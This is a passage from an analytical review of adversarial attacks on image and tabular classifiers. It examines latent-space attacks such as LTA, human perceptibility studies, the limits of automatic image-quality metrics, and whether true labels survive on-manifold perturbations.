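Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues published *Latent Transfer Attack*, or LTA, in March 2026. They attack one classifier, called the surrogate, and test the results on others. LTA encodes a photograph with the VAE of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and changes the code to minimise

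−( average cross-entropy ) + 10 · ( average amount by which pixels exceed the budget )

LTA takes the first average over four randomly resized and cropped copies of the decoded image, because classifiers prepare their inputs differently. The budget is 16/255, or 16 brightness levels on a scale from 0 to 255. LTA takes 150 steps with Adam. After every tenth step, it slightly blurs the latent perturbation to remove artefacts that build up during the search.

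This loss has no margin loss and no L2 penalty on the code, so the search continues after it has fooled the surrogate, and nothing keeps the code near its starting point. That suits an attack on unseen classifiers, since an image that only just fools the surrogate may not fool them. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, LTA fooled nine classifiers (including ResNet-50 itself) on an average of 89.9% of images, compared with 83.4% for the best competing attack. But LTA probably alters images more visibly than a Carlini and Wagner attack through the same VAE would.

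Shaar and colleagues argue that the decoder turns latent changes into smooth changes in the image. They tested this on 100 images with a Fourier transform, which separates a perturbation's broad patterns from its fine ones. LTA's perturbations had more of their energy in broad, low-frequency patterns than those of any other attack they tried, while the energy of the pixel attacks' perturbations extended further into fine texture. They measured each perturbation as the difference from the original photograph, so it includes the VAE's reconstruction error. That error tends to affect fine detail, so the part added by the attack may be even smoother than their plots show.

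Smooth changes can still be easy to see, since a broad patch of the wrong colour can be more obvious than faint grain. In the example shown, LTA's changes were also concentrated on the main object, where a viewer is likely to look.

### What each part of the attack does to the image

Shaar and colleagues also switched parts of the attack on and off. They measured image quality partly with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of two sets of images using features from a neural network called Inception. A lower FID means the sets are more alike. As before, PSNR (higher is better) and LPIPS (lower is better) compare each altered image with its original.

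| Version | Average success | PSNR | LPIPS | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding and decoding only | 10.2% | 25.98 | 0.118 | 34.6 |
| Latent optimisation alone | 96.8% | 19.87 | 0.369 | 122.1 |
| With the pixel penalty | 96.5% | 20.24 | 0.363 | 119.9 |
| With random resizing and cropping | 98.1% | 19.31 | 0.387 | 129.9 |
| With smoothing | 82.0% | 22.98 | 0.204 | 85.0 |
| Full method | 89.9% | 22.26 | 0.235 | 96.9 |

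The second row is the most useful for judging the decoder, because latent optimisation alone produces only decoder outputs. The FID of these images is still three and a half times that of plain reconstructions, so restricting the search to what the decoder can produce did not keep the images close to the originals.

Smoothing restored much of the quality but lowered the success rate by about 15 percentage points. Stronger smoothing improved quality further while reducing success, from 97.8% at the weakest setting to 82.3% at the strongest. Between 50 and 200 steps, success kept rising while LPIPS and FID kept getting worse. An attack that stops pushing once the classifier is wrong should avoid some of this damage, which is one reason to test the margin loss on images.

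### A pixel budget that the images exceed

The pixel penalty had very little effect. Adding it to latent optimisation lowered the FID only from 122.1 to 119.9, and the average success rate stayed between 89.5% and 89.9% when Shaar and colleagues varied the budget from 4 to 32 levels.

The reported image quality shows that LTA does not keep to its budget. With pixels on a scale from 0 to 1,

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀( 1 / mean squared error )

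If every pixel changed by the full 16/255, the mean squared error would be (16/255)², or about 0.0039, and the PSNR would be 24.05. Any image within the 16/255 limit therefore has a PSNR of at least 24.05. The average for LTA was 22.26, so at least some of the images must exceed the limit. That average corresponds to a typical change of about 20 levels. With VGG-16 as the surrogate instead, the average PSNR was 18.75, or about 29 levels.

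This argument works only if the PSNR compares the attacked image with the original photograph. It does, because the first row of the table reports a PSNR of 25.98 for encoding and decoding without an attack. If the comparison were with the VAE's own reconstruction, that row would be a perfect match with an infinite PSNR. Part of the excess is therefore reconstruction error. If that error and the attack's changes are unrelated, reconstruction accounts for roughly two fifths of the squared error.

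The penalty is weak because it averages over all pixels. If every pixel exceeds the budget by 4 levels, the penalty adds only 0.16 to the loss, and the attack can easily gain more than that by raising the cross-entropy. A larger penalty weight might keep the changes within the budget, but the success rates reported for LTA would then no longer apply. The pixel attacks in the comparison all had average PSNRs above 24.05, as a budget of 16 levels requires. So LTA achieved its higher success rates with larger changes than the pixel attacks made.

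### What eight viewers noticed

For the human test, Shaar and colleagues used 50 unaltered photographs and 50 images from each of four attacks. Eight people saw one image at a time and said whether it was original or modified. Two of the attacks, GI-FGSM and P2FA, change pixels directly.

The other, DiffAttack, is more similar to LTA. According to *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), it runs a diffusion model in reverse to turn the photograph into a noisier code, then uses the classifier's gradient to change that code. The diffusion model removes the noise before the code is decoded into an image. Extra loss terms act on the model's attention, partly to preserve the layout of the picture.

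In this table, the quality and success figures are for attacks prepared on ResNet-50.

| Images | Judged original | PSNR | LPIPS | FID | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.5% | – | – | – | – |
| DiffAttack | 57.0% | 23.31 | 0.124 | 49.0 | 51.1% |
| GI-FGSM | 19.2% | 25.86 | 0.323 | 95.8 | 52.2% |
| LTA | 19.0% | 22.26 | 0.235 | 96.9 | 89.9% |
| P2FA | 11.5% | 26.92 | 0.232 | 121.1 | 83.4% |

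An invisible attack should match the 91.5% for unaltered photographs, and even DiffAttack falls well short of that. LTA did no better than GI-FGSM. If all eight people judged all 50 images of each kind, those two attacks differ by one judgement out of 400.

Eight people are too few for precise estimates, as Shaar and colleagues acknowledge. The gap between LTA and unaltered photographs is so large that a bigger study would probably find it too, but the ranking of LTA, GI-FGSM and P2FA could easily change.

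The study also lacks an important control. Viewers never judged photographs that had only been encoded and decoded, so we can't tell how often they noticed the attack and how often the VAE's blurring. DiffAttack, which Zheng notes works in the same latent space, offers a hint. Viewers called 43% of its images modified, even though its LPIPS of 0.124 is barely above the 0.118 for plain reconstructions. A Carlini and Wagner attack that stopped close to the reconstruction might be noticed about as often, though DiffAttack's diffusion steps could also introduce oddities that LPIPS misses.

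Viewers in this study never saw the original next to the altered version, so they could not detect some changes. In an example from Zheng, DiffAttack turned a vegetable in the middle of a photograph into something else and removed a watermark from the background. Someone who sees only the result has no reason to suspect there was a watermark. The study therefore measures whether an image looks tampered with, and a side-by-side comparison would be a stricter test.

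### A larger study of related attacks

Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, ran the most careful human test of this kind, with 346 participants and six attacks that don't limit how far pixels may change. SemAdv, cAdv and NCF alter colours, while DiffAttack, AdvPP and ACA use diffusion models. DiffAttack and ACA search a latent space, as the VAE attack does, but none of the six decodes an altered VAE code directly or uses the Carlini and Wagner objective.

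Participants first had to pass a test for colour blindness and show that they could pick out edited images. Each then rated 50 real photographs and 50 images from a single attack, on a scale from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). Six more images served as attention checks. All the attacked images had fooled the same ResNet-50, which had been trained to resist small pixel changes.

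Fazlija and colleagues compared ratings of real and attacked images with an equivalence test, which an attack passes only if the data rule out an average difference of more than 0.2 points in either direction. They chose 0.2 by simulating many groups of 50 participants and measuring how much the average rating of real photographs varied between groups. An ordinary significance test is unsuitable here because it could fail to find a difference simply because the study was too small.

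| Attack | Fooled the classifier | Rating of attacked images | Rating of real images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |
| SemAdv | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| cAdv | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| NCF | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |

None of the six attacks passed the equivalence test. Failing the test does not by itself prove that people see a difference, but the smallest gap was more than five times the permitted 0.2, so the conclusion hardly depends on that limit. A seventh attack, GA-DMI-FSA, which searches for the smallest change that transfers between classifiers, also failed. Its gap was about 1.0, and it fooled the classifier on only 3.6% of photographs.

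Participants rated the real photographs lower when the attacked images shown with them were more convincing. The photographs averaged 0.59 in the AdvPP study and 1.03 in the NCF study, and participants in the AdvPP study also took longer. A rating therefore depends partly on the other images in the test, so the gap between the ratings of real and attacked images is a better measure than the rating of attacked images alone.

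DiffAttack did much worse here than in the LTA study, where eight viewers accepted 57% of DiffAttack's images. The classifier may explain the difference, since LTA's surrogates were ordinary networks and an attack may need larger changes to fool a network trained to resist small ones. Fazlija and colleagues had also shown their participants what edited images look like, which probably made them more alert. So these results may overstate how visible an attack on an ordinary classifier would be.

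### Where a generative model helped

Learned generators have produced more convincing results in some settings. In *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, Song, Shu and colleagues (2018) searched the latent space of a GAN for handwritten digits that fool a classifier, generating each digit from scratch instead of altering a real one. When people saw a generated digit next to a real one, they picked out the generated digit 76.8% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They picked out the altered digit 92.9% of the time when it came from PGD with a pixel limit large enough to succeed about as often.

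*DiffUE* (2026) reports a stronger result on a different task. It uses a diffusion autoencoder to alter photographs so that other people cannot usefully train a model on them. In a test with 56 photographers, digital artists and social media creators, the altered pictures scored 4.65 for naturalness, compared with 4.90 for unaltered ones and between 2.91 and 3.76 for three methods that change pixels. Changes made through a learned decoder can therefore look natural even to people who work with images. The result is weaker evidence about adversarial attacks, which must move an image across a particular classifier's decision boundary.

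### When automatic scores replace viewers

Human studies cost money, so most work on image attacks relies on automatic measures. The norms used in pixel attacks are poor predictors of what viewers notice. Zheng shows a latent attack that changed at least one pixel by 82% of its full range but left the picture looking almost the same. Attacks with the same limit can also differ in how noticeable they are. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), ten viewers picked out 84% of the images from one pixel attack and about 30% from another, although both attacks had a limit of 16 levels. The viewers had to choose 20 of 40 images, all of which were altered, so these percentages can only be used to rank the attacks.

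In LTA's comparison of four attacks, P2FA had the best PSNR, but viewers found its images the least convincing. PSNR depends on the average squared error, which can be small even when the changes form a conspicuous pattern. SSIM compares the brightness, contrast and structure of small patches, and LPIPS compares features from a neural network, so both can detect patterns that PSNR misses.

Neither score has a threshold below which people stop noticing changes. *RAID* (2025), a dataset of attacked images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, says this of its own measurements and avoids calling its changes imperceptible. Its pixel attacks had an average LPIPS of 0.09 with a limit of 8 levels and 0.24 with a limit of 16. Measured by LPIPS, Stable Diffusion's VAE alone distorts a photograph slightly more than an 8-level attack does, and LTA distorts it about as much as a 16-level attack.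 This comparison is rough because the measurements come from different images.

Some measures score an image without comparing it to the original. Two of these, NIQE and BRISQUE, measure how far the image departs from the usual statistics of natural images, as *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) explains. The attacks tested in that paper had NIQE scores between 4.90 and 5.74, and the unaltered images scored 5.64. By this measure, some attacked images were more natural than the unaltered ones, but NIQE doesn't measure whether a viewer could spot a deformed object.

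Zheng raises a further problem with measures built on neural networks, such as FID, which is calculated from features of the Inception network. An attack on Inception would disturb those features, so the score would reflect the attack on the network as well as any visible change. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) also warns that an attacker can optimise an image to fool a quality measure, and reports nine measures rather than one.

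As an alternative, Zheng proposes a score that divides a measure of the attack's success by the relative drop in SSIM. Zheng measures the drop from the VAE's reconstruction for latent attacks and from the original image for pixel attacks. This separates the attack from the reconstruction error, but a viewer sees both, so the score overstates how good latent attacks look. Suppose a reconstruction has an SSIM of 0.84, and a latent attack and a pixel attack both end at 0.80. The relative drop is about 5% for the latent attack and 20% for the pixel attack, so if both succeed equally, the latent attack scores about four times as high for the same final similarity. Zheng's latent attack scored between 150 and 225, against 15 to 22 for PGD, and Zheng concedes that the comparison is unfair to pixel attacks.

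The human ratings in SCOOTER provide a direct check on automatic measures. Fazlija and colleagues calculated a Fréchet distance like FID, but with features from a newer network, DINOv2. This distance ranked the six attacks in exactly the reverse order of people's ratings of the attacked images. NCF, which people found the least convincing, had by far the best distance, and AdvPP had the worst.

Sample size may explain much of the reversed ranking in SCOOTER, because FID tends to be larger when it is computed from fewer images. NCF succeeded on about 2,700 photographs and AdvPP on only 241. In LTA's comparison, where all the attacks started from the same 1,000 photographs, FID ranked the four attacks in the same order as the viewers did. Four attacks are too few to establish that FID is reliable, but SCOOTER's result is not good evidence that FID gives better scores to visibly altered images.

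A comparison image by image avoids this problem. Fazlija and colleagues correlated human ratings with 15 measures that compare an altered image with its original. The best overall was TOPIQ, which uses a neural network to judge quality with attention to what the picture shows. Its rank correlation with people was 0.46 for SemAdv and 0.27 for DiffAttack, but only 0.10 for AdvPP and slightly below zero for cAdv. (A correlation of 1 would mean that it put the images in the same order as people did.)

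Noise in the human ratings explains some of the weak correlations, since many images had only two or three ratings. It doesn't explain the AdvPP result well, because those images had about ten ratings each. TOPIQ doesn't seem to measure whatever made some AdvPP images more convincing than others.

Fazlija and colleagues also asked GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, to rate the images on the same scale as the participants. It gave negative ratings to 89% to 95% of the images from four attacks, but to only 61% of ACA's and 29% of AdvPP's. Newer models may do better. Rating every image from one attack would cost about $5 at most, compared with about £215 for a human study. Researchers could therefore use such a model to reject obviously visible attacks before paying for human viewers.

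## Does the true label survive the change?

Studies of latent attacks on tabular data have not yet checked whether the true label survives, and results on images are mixed. If a latent attack turns a handwritten 5 into a real 6 and the classifier says 6, the usual success formula counts that correct answer as a mistake. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) describes PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 confined to an approximate data manifold. The perturbations that moved a plane towards the class "bird" had visible features of a bird, and they were longer than those from attacks kept off the manifold.

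### What the definition rules out

In symbols, the definition from Stutz and colleagues sets two conditions for an altered input x̃ whose original label is y:

f(x̃) ≠ y, and p(y | x̃) > p(y′ | x̃) for every other class y′

Here f is the classifier's label, and p(y | x̃) is the true probability that the altered input x̃ belongs to class y. An attack that meets only the first condition has changed the true label.

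Stutz, Hein and Schiele give a minimal example in *Supplementary Material for Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, where every member of one class is the number 0 and every member of the other is the number ε. Any accurate classifier changes its output when an input moves from 0 to ε, and it should, because every real input at ε belongs to the second class.

They use the same reasoning against a 2018 argument by Tsipras and colleagues that no classifier can be both accurate and robust on an artificial dataset. In their example, one feature matches the label 90% of the time, and the other has a Gaussian distribution centred on 3 for one class and −3 for the other. The adversary moves the second feature from 3 to −3. The other class is then more than seven million times as probable as the original one, whatever the first feature is, so the classifier should change its answer.

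A stricter definition comes from Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2025), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*. They call an attack consistent if it leaves the true score unchanged, where the true score is the quantity that determines how probable each class is. A small example shows how much the choice of definition matters. Suppose the true class depends only on whether x₁ is positive, but the classifier uses the sign of x₁ + 0.5x₂. It labels a record at (0.5, 0.4) correctly. These are the shortest changes that take the record to the classifier's boundary:

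| What the change must preserve | Where the record ends up | Length of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−0.06, 0.12) | 0.63 |
| The true label | Right beside (0, 0) | 0.64 |
| The true score, x₁ | (0.5, −1.0) | 1.40 |

The Carlini and Wagner attack searches for the first of these changes. After that change x₁ is negative, so the record belongs to the other class and the classifier is right to change its prediction. The second change satisfies the definition from Stutz and colleagues, but it leaves the record at the very edge of its class. The third leaves the true class as clear as it was before, but it moves the record more than twice as far.

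### Letters, digits, clothes and faces

Stutz and colleagues tried to hold the label fixed in two ways. With their synthetic letters, they changed only the shift, shear, scale and rotation, and kept the letter and font the same. They relied on the class-specific VAE-GANs described earlier for three real datasets: EMNIST, the Fashion-MNIST pictures of clothing, and the CelebA photographs of faces, which the classifier sorted into male and female.

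According to the supplement, ordinary adversarial images left the manifold at nearly a right angle because the classifier's loss, after successful training, is close to zero everywhere on the manifold. The loss gradient therefore has almost no component along the manifold and points away from it. The flat loss would also explain why on-manifold examples were harder to find, since a latent attack can use only the part of the gradient along directions the decoder can produce. The logit margin may be less affected, because it can still vary where cross-entropy is practically zero.

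The on-manifold examples were meaningful edits, such as an 8 without its tail. But the learned decoders were imperfect. Some altered letters, including an irregular A, were no longer strictly on the true manifold, and most altered CelebA faces were not very realistic.

A separate decoder for each class makes a changed label less likely but doesn't rule it out. A decoder trained on 5s produces images that resemble some 5s, but the definition requires 5 to be the most probable class for the image. If 5s and 6s are equally common and an image is ten times as likely to occur among the 6s, it has a 91% probability of being a 6, even if the decoder for 5s produced it. The synthetic letters have the same weakness because they run from A to J and can rotate by up to 90 degrees, and an H on its side looks much like an I with serifs.

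### Is on-manifold robustness just accuracy?

An on-manifold adversarial example is an input that the data distribution could have produced and that the classifier gets wrong. Stutz and colleagues therefore regard it as an ordinary generalisation error and conclude that robustness to such examples "is essentially generalization".

To test this, they trained classifiers on between 250 and 40,000 images. More training images lowered the test error and the success rate of on-manifold attacks. The relationship was strong for the synthetic letters and EMNIST and weaker for Fashion-MNIST, where the altered images were less like real errors. Training with on-manifold examples also reduced test error, especially when there were few training images and the decoder was accurate. The success of ordinary pixel attacks hardly depended on test error, except among classifiers trained to resist them.

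These results are good evidence of a link, but "essentially" overstates it. Test error is the share of random inputs that a classifier gets wrong, whereas an attack searches near each input for a mistake. Two classifiers with the same test error can therefore differ greatly in how easy they are to attack. Vilucchio and colleagues derive a formula for linear classifiers on Gaussian data. By this formula, if a classifier has a test error of 4.5% and changes can be up to a fifth of a typical record's length, a consistent attack exists for about 9% of records with 16 features, 63% with 1,000 features and nearly all with 100,000.

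The supplement also has the image experiment closest to the attack on tables. It runs a Carlini and Wagner attack through the class-specific decoders, giving the margin loss and the distance penalty equal weight, as He and colleagues do, but setting κ to 1.5 and taking 120 steps with Adam. In the published plots for EMNIST, the attack succeeds on roughly 50% to 60% of images, although the classifiers' test error is only a few percent. PGD with a limit on the Euclidean length of the latent change succeeds on about 3% at most.

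The difference probably comes from how far each attack can move the code. PGD could move it by 0.3. At a learning rate of 0.005, Adam can move each coordinate by about 0.6 in 120 steps, which for a code of ten numbers is a Euclidean distance of up to 1.9. Stutz and colleagues still found that success rose with test error for both attacks. But we can infer little about generalisation from an attack's success rate unless we also know how far the attack could move the code.

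Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022) got less consistent results from training in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*. They used generators that take the class as an input, which is another way to keep the label fixed. The table gives classifier accuracy in percent after ordinary training or training on one kind of attack.

| Dataset | Training | No attack | Pixel PGD | Latent PGD |
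|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 98.8 | 3.9 | 10.7 |
| MNIST | On pixel attacks | 98.7 | 95.5 | 15.5 |
| MNIST | On latent attacks | 98.6 | 2.1 | 96.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 91.8 | 5.4 | 3.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | On pixel attacks | 80.7 | 50.2 | 8.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | On latent attacks | 78.9 | 3.2 | 26.7 |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 74.7 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| ImageNet | On pixel attacks | 73.3 | 38.9 | 7.2 |
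| ImageNet | On latent attacks | 78.1 | 0.0 | 27.5 |

Training on latent attacks raised ordinary accuracy by 3.4 percentage points on ImageNet but lowered it by 12.9 points on CIFAR-10. Accuracy should not have fallen if on-manifold robustness were the same as generalisation. The CIFAR-10 generator may have produced poor images or changed some labels, and the limit on latent changes was also larger there (0.1, against 0.02 on ImageNet). Yüksel and colleagues saw a similar drop on CIFAR-10 when they trained with VAE-GANs.

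Training on either pixel or latent attacks gave little or no protection against the other kind. Xiao and colleagues explain this with a model of Gaussian data in which pixel attacks push along the directions where the data vary least, and latent attacks push along the directions where the data vary most. They also conclude that on-manifold attacks succeed more often than ordinary ones. For classifiers with ordinary training, the table supports this only on CIFAR-10.

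The MNIST results give some indirect evidence about labels. A classifier can recognise 96.8% of the attacked digits only if something in the images still identifies the original class. That could be the shape of the digit, or a trace that the generator leaves for each input class. The 26.7% on CIFAR-10 is harder to interpret, because either the attacks were strong or many of the pictures no longer showed the original class.

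Xiao and colleagues also ran a version that limits the change in pixels, which makes the true label less likely to change. An ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy fell to 12% when the attack was restricted to the 500 directions in which a class's training images vary most, and to 22% when it was restricted to the 500 in which they vary least. This is better evidence that classifiers make mistakes along the directions of real variation, although 500 directions are far more than the 20 or so estimated for a CIFAR-10 class.

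### One autoencoder for every class

In their supplement, Stutz and colleagues also test what happens without class-specific decoders. They trained one VAE-GAN on all classes together and cut the limit on each latent coordinate from 0.3 to 0.1 to keep the labels from changing. Some altered EMNIST characters still changed class. On both the synthetic letters and EMNIST, classifiers trained on the altered examples were slightly less accurate than those trained normally, whereas training with class-specific decoders had improved accuracy. Stutz and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to the changed labels but don't report how many changed.

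He and colleagues also train one VAE for all classes, without label conditioning, because their attack is untargeted. But conditioning can also keep a record in its original class, which matters as much for an untargeted attack as for a targeted one.

What this means for their results is an inference, since they report no check of the true labels. Their classification head pushes the codes of different classes apart. An attack that lowers the margin will probably move a code towards another class, and it can end in one of three places:

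- In the original class's region, where the classifier has made a real mistake.
- In a gap between the classes. If no real record could occur there, the definition gives no answer, because the class probabilities are undefined.
- In the other class's region, where the classifier is right.

The published measures can't distinguish a record that fools the classifier from one whose true class has changed. The success formula compares the classifier's output with the record's original label. The outlier test checks whether a code is typical of the training codes as a whole, so a record that has moved into the middle of another class passes. He et al. also plot original and altered records together and take their near-perfect overlap as a sign of realism. But the overlap could look just as good if the attack had turned every phishing site into a typical legitimate one and vice versa.

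The better the classifier, the more likely a successful attack is to change the true label. If a classifier always chose the class that is truly most probable, any record that crossed its boundary would also cross the true one, so every successful attack on a record it first labelled correctly would change the true label. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (2022) cites a related result from an earlier human assessment, in which artificial inputs that caused errors were more likely to be invalid if researchers had generated them for a high-quality system than for a low-quality one.

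Raising κ protects a successful attack against rounding, but it may also change the true label of some records. Suppose a record's code is a single number, 2, its true class changes at 0, and the classifier's boundary is at 0.3. An attack that stops just below 0.3 has found a mistake. If a larger κ pushes the code another 0.5, to about −0.2, the true class has changed too, so the classifier is right and the attack's success is false.

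In many tables, the columns don't fully determine the label. Two people with identical entries in Adult can have incomes on different sides of the threshold, so an altered record could have either label. With κ at 0, the attack stops near the point where the classifier scores the two classes equally. If those scores roughly match the true probabilities, the original label has about a 50% chance of being correct for the altered record.

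Training a VAE for each class would reduce the risk, but it needs enough records in each class. German has about 700 training records in total, and a single VAE already reconstructs them badly. *Manifold-Constrained Adversarial Training for Long-Tailed Robustness via Geometric Alignment* (2026) addresses a similar shortage for images by training one small generator per class on a classifier's internal features, which are simpler to model than pixels. But those generators output features, so an attack on tabular data would still need a way to turn them back into records.

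### Ways to check a label

For images, researchers can ask people whether the true label still applies. In *Fine-Grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2019) attacked the latent variables of StyleGAN, a GAN that produces detailed photographs. They showed each of 4,800 altered images, drawn from 12 classes, to three workers, who chose a label from a list. The majority vote matched the true label for 99.2% of the images. The figure was 99.7% when the attack changed the variables for fine detail and 98.7% when it changed those for broader style.

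So a latent attack can preserve labels very well, at least when the classes are far apart. Ten of the twelve classes in the label study were types of scene and the other two were cars and cats, and a few small steps in the code are unlikely to turn a cat into a car. Faces, which the study didn't include, are a harder case. In attacks on a gender classifier, Poursaeed and colleagues noticed that some changes removed men's beards or made women's faces more masculine, which moved the picture towards the class the classifier then chose.

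In *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) searched the latent spaces of VAEs, GANs and diffusion models for images that classifiers get wrong. Their search used a genetic algorithm instead of gradients and stopped at the first error. They then had 364 people assess whether each image was valid and whether it kept its label. An image can be valid without keeping its label, and one of their examples is a valid handwritten digit that had become a different digit. VAEs did well enough on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, diffusion models produced up to 80% more images that were valid and kept their label.

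The result of a vote depends on the question asked and the level of agreement required. *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (2025) reports a study in which five annotators saw two images and said whether they showed the "same item". This tests whether an object keeps its identity, which is stricter than keeping its class, but seeing the original may also make people more willing to recognise it in the altered version. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) counts a label as changed only if at least about 70% of people agree on a new one. That rule suits attacks meant to change the label, but for attacks meant to preserve it, people should have to agree on the old label, because otherwise ambiguous images will count as successes.

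Researchers need people to vote on whether an image's true label changed, because an attack may not have the intended effect. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes attacks designed to change an image's true label without changing the classifier's output. In one test, people agreed that the label had changed for 14 images and had stayed the same for 74.

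Checking labels with a second classifier is cheaper than using a panel of people. Song and colleagues required a classifier built into their GAN to keep recognising the intended class while the target classifier got it wrong. But the second classifier also makes mistakes, and a search for images on which the two disagree may find those instead of the target's mistakes. Poursaeed and colleagues say the requirement also lowers image quality. When they trained classifiers on images made under it, accuracy on clean images fell by 1.1 to 1.4 percentage points across three datasets, whereas training on images from their own method raised it by about half a point. Either wrong labels or unrealistic images could cause such a drop, so training results are only weak evidence about labels.

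Some labels stay true however the latent code changes. *Breaking Latent Prior Bias in Detectors for Generalizable AIGC Image Detection* (2025) describes latent attacks on detectors of AI-generated images. The altered image still comes from a generator, so the label "AI-generated" remains correct. Training on these examples improved the detector's accuracy on other generators' images more than training on pixel attacks did. This fits the view that latent examples help a classifier generalise when their labels are right.

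Few of these checks work on tables. People can't tell someone's income from a census record, so their votes would only be guesses. Pendigits is an exception because its columns are pen coordinates, so someone could draw the altered strokes and ask people which digit they see. The attack succeeded on 54% to 97% of those records, depending on the classifier, and the drawings could be used to count how many had become another digit. For other tables, the best option is synthetic data with a known rule for the label. Zhou and colleagues already generated four-column datasets from equations, so the relationships between columns are known. If the label also follows a known rule, software can compute the true label of every altered record and count only the classifier's real mistakes.
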